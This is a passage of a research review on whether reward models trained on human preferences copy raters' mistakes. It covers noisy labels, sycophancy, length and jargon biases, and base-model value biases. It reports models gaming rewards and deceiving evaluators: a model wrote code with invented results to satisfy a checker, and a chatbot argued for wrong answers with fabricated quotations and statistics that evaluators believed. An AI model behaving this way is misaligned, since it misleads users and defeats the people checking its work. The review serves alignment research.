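In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of the stored answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Suppose the model tries one of these altered problems eight times, gets it right four times and gives the stored wrong answer twice. Only the two attempts that match the stored answer earn a reward, so training makes that mistake more likely.

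Most models improved about as much with up to 30% of the answers wrong as they did with correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers, but Llama models deteriorated once half were wrong. Qwen models also deteriorated at that point on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

In mathematics, Llama's reward during training rose almost equally fast however many of the training answers were wrong. Its reasoning often didn't support its final answers, even when they were correct. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers, which is equally easy whether they are right or wrong. To test this, they gave a Llama model extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, followed by examples of worked reasoning. The model then improved even when 70% of the training answers were wrong. Worked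 examples alone gave no meaningful improvement at that error rate.

Qwen's tolerance may be weaker evidence that it resists errors than it seems. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of a problem from that test, the model completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so many of the problems were probably in its training data. The survey also describes work by Zhu and Kang with similar wrong answers, in which accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%. About 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were right.

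Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a checker's initial error rate can be a poor predictor of the final result of training. They trained models on sums with a perfect checker and then built specific faults into it. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen recovered by learning to reply in Chinese.

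Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code with an invented result. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

In another comparison, one checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and a second accepted them on only one side. The second therefore made fewer mistakes at the start, but it led to worse results because it rewarded a consistent bias. Errors that a reward model has copied from its raters could similarly harm a chatbot trained on its scores.

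### Error rate, predictability and number of labels

When label errors are purely random, the error rate mostly affects how many labels a reward model needs. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the model needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to reach the precision it would get from correct ones. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

Experiments roughly fit this picture. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise made 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons wrong. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though less cleanly, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise would take more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences after replacing some of the grades with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 80.4% with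 a quarter of the grades replaced and 72.2% with three quarters replaced. It fell almost to chance, at 53.2%, only when every grade was random.

The same paper found that shifting the grades in a consistent way did almost no harm. Predictable errors matter when they change which answer wins, but if they change only how strongly that answer seems to win, the model still learns the right order.

The rate of those errors limits the damage, since a student that copies every mistake is still as accurate as its supervisor. Within that limit, the damage depends mainly on how easily the student can predict the errors. The strongest evidence is Burns and colleagues' prompt test, which made the supervisor's labels easier to predict without changing their accuracy. Nearly all of the student's gain disappeared.

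More labels help a reward model average out random errors, but they also give it more chances to learn predictable ones. A developer who knows only the raters' error rate can't tell whether another 100,000 labels will make the reward model better or worse.

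## Do reward models trained on human preferences copy human mistakes?

Pretraining text is full of human judgments, so a strong model can probably copy human mistakes more easily than it can copy a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with small models as supervisors may therefore show less copying than there will be with human raters.

Reward models might also copy fewer mistakes than the models in those experiments because preference labels usually come from many people. Mistakes peculiar to one rater partly average out, so a reward model learns mainly the mistakes that raters share. In the experiments, one small model labels the whole dataset, so its peculiar mistakes recur throughout.

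The evidence on human mistakes is less direct than the evidence on weak models, because most preference datasets record only what raters chose, not which answer was right. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model, which would combine human mistakes with known right answers.

### How well can language models predict people?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On people who weren't in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, which corresponds to giving a typical choice a probability of 64%. Llama without the fine-tuning had a loss of 0.58 (56%), almost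 as good as models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, which had a loss of 0.56 (57%).

The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, 0.15% as many as the model already had. This fits Christiano's suggestion that a simulator of people needs little more than a pointer to what the model already represents. But 10 million choices is far more data than most reward models are trained on.

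People may also be easier to predict than other agents. In a set of economic games, Centaur's accuracy was 64% when predicting human responses and 35% when predicting those of an artificial agent with matched statistics. But Centaur had been trained on human choices, so this is weak evidence about an ordinary base model.

Centaur had advantages that a reward model lacks. It was given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, while a reward model gets no information about the rater. Many of the experiments also involved simple repeated decisions, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Judging whether a program works is probably more like the logic questions held out of Centaur's training data. On those, Centaur gave a typical response a probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for plain Llama. Both probabilities may be low partly because the questions allowed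 more possible responses.

A model can predict people's choices well without predicting their mistakes well, because many human choices are sensible. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) makes the similar point that accuracy on individual decisions doesn't show whether a model has captured a bias in the population. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur as a model of human cognition. Those concerns matter less here, since a reward model can copy a mistake without making it for human reasons.

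A reward model needs to predict how a group of raters would divide, and *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to this. The best model tested scored 40.8 out of 100 at reproducing how groups of people respond. Scores rose steadily with model size and correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. So the models most likely to recognise a rater's mistake were also the best at simulating people. Training models to follow instructions made them worse at simulating people on questions where people disagree. A reward model built on a chat assistant might therefore start out slightly worse at predicting its raters than one built on a base model.

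These results make copying feasible. To find out whether it happens, researchers have to look at trained reward models.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, is the best-known example of a mistake that reward models might copy from people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first looked for it in the human raters' labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from those features.

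Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The formula, which used 23 features, predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The reward model may have learned little about the raters beyond those features, or noisy labels may have limited the accuracy of both.

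The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from AI labels. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

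The test was severe because another reward model had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The 95% therefore partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. The 45% is hard to interpret because the reward model may not have known the right answer on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 thought most likely to be true.

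The same reward model selected truthful answers more often when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation for its mistakes. The network evidently had some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't reflect.

Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pairs without internet access tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, which is what copying would produce. But widespread misconceptions are also common in the text a base model learns from, so the reward model could have picked up the same errors from that text instead of from human raters.

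Later evidence makes the raters look less sycophantic. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They used an AI grader, which matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items, to score how far each answer went along with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

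| User's claim | Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In the Anthropic data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, raters leaned towards agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, showed the opposite pattern. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred answers that resisted an invalid claim. So whether raters reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they think they are judging. The earlier analysis included truthfulness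 among its 23 features and still found that matching the user's beliefs had an effect, so these results don't overturn it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can become sycophantic even if its raters aren't. If most users in the data are right, raters will mostly choose answers that agree with the user, because those answers are correct. A model could learn from this that agreement itself is good, and then favour it when the user is wrong.

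### Copied, exaggerated or inherited

A reward model's bias may come from its raters, from a correlation in the data that the model relies on more than the raters do, or from pretraining, if that already inclined the network towards some kinds of text. Reward models don't match their raters on every kind of pair, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is wrong to attribute every systematic bias in a reward learned from preferences to the feedback.

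In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models directly with human raters, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For jargon, one answer might explain that exercise keeps blood pressure healthy, while the other makes the same point with "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o wrote both versions by adding the feature to an answer and then removing it, so that both had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same kind of pairs.

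| Feature | How often people preferred it | How often reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| List format | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

Reward models seem to have copied their preference for lists from people. In the controlled pairs, people and reward models favoured lists about equally and disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The training labels also favoured lists: when only one of two answers had a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. This preference may not be a mistake, because readers may reasonably find a list easier to use when the content is the same.

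When two answers differed only in jargon, people mostly preferred the one without it, but the reward models showed almost no preference. In the training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts who give good answers also use technical terms. The models seem to have learned to give some reward for the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as magnifying a subtle pattern in the data, but on these figures the models favoured jargon no more than their training labels did. Their error was to keep rewarding it when it no longer came with a better answer.

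The training labels are a less likely source of the reward models' preference for long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with the labels much as it did with people's choices on the controlled pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer. If the labels didn't favour long answers overall, the preference may have come from pretraining. Wu's experiment is consistent with this, since scores still followed length when the labels were randomly swapped and so contained no information. But the labels might have rewarded length in combination with something else, such as detail, which a simple correlation would miss.

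People and reward models chose the flattering answer at similar rates, but that doesn't establish copying, because they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. If people choose flattery half the time, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on 50%. The reward models therefore reproduced very little of people's judgment about when flattery is welcome. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the pairs that had a clear majority.

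To tell the causes apart, one needs to know what people prefer when only the feature changes, what the training labels favour, and what happens when the base model changes but the labels stay the same:

| Cause | People's choices when only the feature differs | Training labels | Same labels, different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied human bias | Favour the feature about as much as the reward model does | Favour the feature | Bias stays |
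| Exaggerated correlation | Favour it less than the reward model does | Favour it, because it goes with better answers | Bias mostly stays |
| Inherited from pretraining | May favour it or not | Need not favour it | Bias changes |

The comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers the first two measurements but not the last. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) covers the last for a different kind of bias. The researchers trained reward models from different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in their values, and the researchers traced these differences to the base models.

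Even the first two measurements are limited, because different people judged the controlled pairs and labelled the training data. Most of the judges were online workers who had to pay close attention and justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less impressed by long words. If the original raters worked faster and liked jargon, the models could have copied them and still disagreed with the new judges. Some of the training labels also came from language models, although the analysis treats them all as human. The cleanest test would be to have the original raters judge the controlled pairs under their original working conditions.

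The causes can also act together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a reward model may pick up a shift in raters' judgment by scoring particular wording higher. The bias would start with the raters, but the model could apply it to answers that wouldn't have fooled them.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models still show sycophancy and overconfidence, and that their scores depend on which model's writing style an answer resembles. Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the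 experiment shows only that an AI judge's scores can make a model more sycophantic.

### When a chatbot trains on the biased reward

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the chatbot trained on it. Shapira and colleagues derive this for the standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training.

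Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. With β at 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the chatbot agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time, but a chatbot that started at 1% would agree less than 7% of the time. Training amplifies a bias most when the starting model is undecided, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

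This calculation takes the bias as given. Wen and colleagues measured how training a chatbot on an imperfect reward derived from human judgment affects the people who evaluate it. Besides the programming task described earlier, they used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The chatbot, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Evaluators, who had access to the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned twice as much if they were right.

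The researchers trained the question-answering chatbot on two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. As in the programming task, training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the chatbot's work:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
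|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the chatbot was trained on the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The chatbot had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. In the programming task, its code became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

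For comparison, the researchers trained the same chatbots with a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators were more often unsure, because this reward did not train the chatbot to argue persuasively. So most of the harm came from faults in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

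The experiment doesn't show where those faults came from. A reward model might favour arguments with quotations because its raters found quotations convincing. It might instead overrate quotations because they usually accompany correct answers, or because it favoured authoritative text from the start. In each case the chatbot would learn to invent quotations, and hurried readers might believe them. The rise in approval does suggest that the reward models and the evaluators shared some weaknesses, since answers that exploited only flaws specific to a reward model would probably have looked strange to people. But the evaluators weren't the people whose labels had trained the reward models, and the judges who provided the labels for one of those models had worked without a time limit.

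The programming result is even weaker evidence about copying, because the reward was a hand-written rule. Its scores correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The rule therefore imitated a human weakness well, but it didn't learn that weakness from labels.

To identify the cause, researchers would have to build, for each trick the trained chatbot used, pairs of responses that differ only in that trick, and compare the reward model's scores with its raters' judgments and its training labels.

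### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Knowing that a reward model overvalues length, a developer might simply subtract points for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a recent open reward model. Their strongest penalty took off 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times:

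| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. The chatbot's stated confidence also became a less reliable sign of which answers were correct, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

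Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to connections between features of an answer. Expressing doubt takes words, so under the strongest penalty, ten tokens of hedging lower an answer's score by 0.8 points. Reward models also already tend to score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also lower accuracy by leaving the chatbot less room to reason. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

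The reward model stayed the same throughout. The penalty reduced the reward the chatbot could get by exploiting one of the reward model's biases, and the chatbot then learned to exploit others. This matters for human mistakes because raters make many of them, and developers can only correct the ones they have noticed.

An ordinary test of the reward model wouldn't reveal the problem, because it uses a fixed set of answers and training moves the chatbot towards answers that the set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical results on a fixed test, can succeed with one starting chatbot and do harm with another, even if the test includes perfect knowledge of which answers are good. To find out whether a correction succeeds or does harm, a developer has to optimise answers against the corrected reward, then measure their quality and the other features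 that might have changed.

A published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers in one test. But among answers to the same question, four leading reward models now tended to give shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

Sycophancy could shift in the same way. When eight chatbots responded to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between chatbots and prompts. A penalty on length could therefore favor flattery, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out the possibility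 that one bias had replaced another.

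## Do stronger base models make reward models with better judgment?

If preference labels mainly select knowledge that a base model already has, a better base model should turn the same labels into a better reward model. The larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but those supervisors were small language models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with human judgments by training reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same votes from an internet forum.

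### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

The votes came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote answers up or down. The researchers picked pairs of answers to the same question at random and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. All three base models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and each trained on the pairs once, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers then measured the loss on three kinds of test:

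| Test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer that contains a factual error, is incomplete or misses the point | Loss fell at all three sizes |
| Objective | Choose the correct answer to a problem in coding, mathematics or science, or the one that follows exact instructions | 1.5B: no improvement on any test. 7B: slight improvement on two, but worse on some harder ones. 72B: improvement on all six |
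| Subjective | Choose the answer preferred by Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

The objective results favour the view that strong reward models use their own knowledge. All three models learned from the same votes, none of which were on the test problems, but only the largest consistently got better at identifying correct answers.

This doesn't prove the largest model has better judgment than the voters. Many StackExchange users know their subject and can test code before voting on it. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the votes favoured the right answer or how well the voters would have done on the tests, so a model that had only learned the opinions of well-informed voters might have scored just as well. A falling loss can also mean a model has become less confident in its wrong choices without changing them. Even after further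 training on human preferences from HelpSteer2, the 72B model chose correctly in only 59.6% of pairs on graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 50%.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that training on the labels brings out knowledge the model already has. The researchers trained the 7B model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone, and it predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as a model trained on pairs from all of StackExchange (62.9% against 62.8%). A model can't learn much about what makes a good reply to a request for travel advice from votes on mathematics answers, so most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

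The choice of voters still mattered. The same base model trained on 800,000 pairs from Reddit predicted only 55.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes. On RM-Bench, a test that includes coding, mathematics and factual errors, it scored 60.7%, while the model trained on StackExchange scored 72.5%.

### The larger model's advantage grows with more labels

Wang and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets of very different sizes. The averages below cover eight objective tests, with the scores adjusted for length and formatting:

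| Preference data | 7B | 72B | Advantage of the larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 67.3% | 69.7% | 2.4 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 68.1% | 72.2% | 4.1 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 72.4% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| StackExchange votes, then HelpSteer2 | 69.9% | 74.9% | 5.0 |

The larger model did better each time, as the optimists would predict, but its advantage more than doubled between the smallest dataset and the largest. If the labels only had to point to a notion of correctness the model already had, a few thousand might have been enough to bring out its full advantage. The datasets also differ in subject and quality, so size may not fully explain the growth. Still, it seems to take many labels to teach a model to separate correctness from everything that usually accompanies it.

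The 72B model's loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs of forum answers. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. We can't tell from the loss curve alone what the model had found, but a drop that late makes it unlikely that a few dozen labels could have identified the right feature.

### From length to the voters' other reasons

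Early in training, the models used length as a shortcut. They agreed with the voters on 82% of pairs where the voters chose the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where the voters chose the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second rose. The voters did favour longer answers somewhat, but the models favoured them more, and this difference shrank with more data and with larger models.

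So a stronger base model can help a reward model rely less on a shortcut. But the reward model then fits the voters' actual choices more closely, including their mistakes.

Results on subjective tests were flat partly because Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 favored long, heavily formatted answers more than the larger reward models did, which lowered the models' scores. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except at predicting GPT-4's verdicts. More training pairs still didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters' preferences also differ from the other raters' in ways the team hasn't identified. If so, a flat score on these tests is weak evidence of whether the model's judgment improved.

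### Following instructions or sounding familiar

When votes on mathematics help a model to judge conversation, this does not necessarily mean that the model has learned what a good answer is. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found similar transfer in earlier models and investigated the cause. They trained LLaMA-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, to choose between answers to Python programming tasks. It then chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history.

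The researchers next wrote examples in which the answer that follows the instruction looks less like ordinary internet text than the answer that breaks it. In a simplified version, a user asks for the name of an animal that barks, mentions that a reply in capital letters would earn $100, and forbids capital letters. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on examples like this. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour a persona, the kind of writer common on the internet, rather than to check whether an answer follows the instruction.

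Part of the explanation was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The reward models typically scored the more predictable answer higher. This works well on most tests because the correct answer, to a history question for example, is usually also the more predictable one.

Rater mistakes can't explain much of this. The researchers had paired clearly good answers with clearly bad ones, and a student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels. The labels fitted both rules, as they do for the translator and the simulator when nobody makes a mistake. Pretraining apparently favoured the persona. Several methods that work with a model's internal representations did better than ordinary training on the 15 hardest tests, but they were still close to chance or below it on 6 of them.

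Better pretraining may not fix the problem, since a better language model presumably also represents personas in more detail. Clymer and colleagues cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which larger instruction-trained models made human-like mistakes more often. But these results are from 2023, and the larger reward models in *WorldPM* were good at rejecting fluent but flawed answers, so current models may rely less on familiarity.

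### Freedom or love

Pretraining can also determine a reward model's scores on questions with no correct answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traced differences in reward models' values to their base models. The researchers had two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

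To see whether this pattern was general, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They sorted words using a list from psychology that separates agency (success, skills) from communion (friends, relationships). On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

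The same split appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words, before any training as assistants. The researchers also worked out which reward would turn one assistant model into the other. Since training on a reward multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

$$r(\text{word}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_{\text{Llama}}(\text{word})}{p_{\text{Gemma}}(\text{word})} + \text{constant}$$

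This formula would give a high reward to a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million in Llama and one in a billion in Gemma, though neither model is likely to write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" then had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" had the lowest of any real word, −0.39.

They repeated this for 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The difference mostly grew with model size. So stronger pretraining didn't bring the two families closer to a shared standard, though a question like this may not have one.

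Preference training narrowed the difference but did not reliably remove it. The researchers trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same 77,000 preferences with identical settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, the gap became small after roughly 100,000 preferences, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after that many.

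Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's values too. If so, Le and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the pretrained model could protect a base model's biases along with its knowledge.

These experiments suggest that pretraining can give a reward model initial preferences that persist through tens of thousands of labels, as the optimistic argument requires. But the preferences in these experiments were for freedom or love. A base model could just as well start with a preference for confident prose, which careful raters would then have to overcome.

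### Benchmark rank and social bias

Developers usually judge reward models by benchmarks such as RewardBench. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked whether a high rank predicts good judgment on social questions. They compared 24 models, some of which were chat models trained directly on preferences. Higher RewardBench scores were strongly associated with choosing safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance in such a small group.

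Rank was a less consistent guide to stereotypes. In one test, a model reads a short context and scores two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the continuation that went against the stereotype 49% of the time, which seems perfectly neutral. Broken down by subject, its choices weren't neutral at all:

| Subject of the stereotype | How often Skywork-8B chose against it |
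|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Occupation | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |

Twelve of 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite. Models with a higher benchmark rank tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this was mostly a difference between families of base models, and there was no link with rank within a family. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the base model's family predicts these results better than rank does. They can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of preference data, because the higher-ranked models are also newer and were trained on overlapping datasets.

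Some apparent failures of judgment came from how the researchers asked the question. INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five models they studied in detail, chose the morally acceptable action in only 39.4% of one set of everyday cases. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised this to 99.6%. The model evidently had the knowledge, but its ordinary scores didn't reflect it. Similarly, Claude 2's reward model chose truthful answers more often when asked for truth. A stronger base model may therefore know much more than the reward model's default scores show.

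### Choosing between research proposals

Most of these tests have answers that a competent person can check. Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which projects will be worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. The models were prompted general-purpose chatbots, not reward models trained on preference labels, so the results bear only on the judgment that a reward model might start with.

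Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time.

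The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only barely. It scored 48% when it did little reasoning, which suggests that it had some relevant judgment but needed more reasoning to apply it. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

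In another version, the models saw a few examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules for predicting the rater, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, instead of judging the research itself.

Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5. These did no better, and none clearly beat chance. General progress in AI evidently doesn't guarantee progress on this task, though the benchmark is too small to detect slight changes.

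It is less clear that the models have poor judgment, because the standard is the opinion of ten researchers. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. If one proposal in each pair was better, and the researchers erred independently and equally often, each of them picked the worse one about 38% of the time. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views on what matters in research. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web.

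Models have done much better when judged against experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, received the results from a separate coding agent and decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency. The task also differs from a reward model's, because a model that sees its results can correct a bad first choice, while a reward model has to score the proposal before anyone has run the experiment.

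## Can a model's own judgment be drawn out without the flawed labels?

If a base model already represents which answers are good, developers might get a better reward model by ignoring the raters. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation, because nobody outside the model supplies labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). The base model labels a set of examples, and the researchers then train it on those labels as if people had written them.

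### Searching for labels that fit together

ICM gives each possible set of labels D a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

P measures mutual predictability. The method hides one label at a time, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. P is the sum of these log probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both marked true, and counts each pair twice, once in each order. The constant α sets the balance between P and I and starts at 50.

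Take three claims: 5 + 5 = 8, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 4 = 7. The probabilities below are invented.

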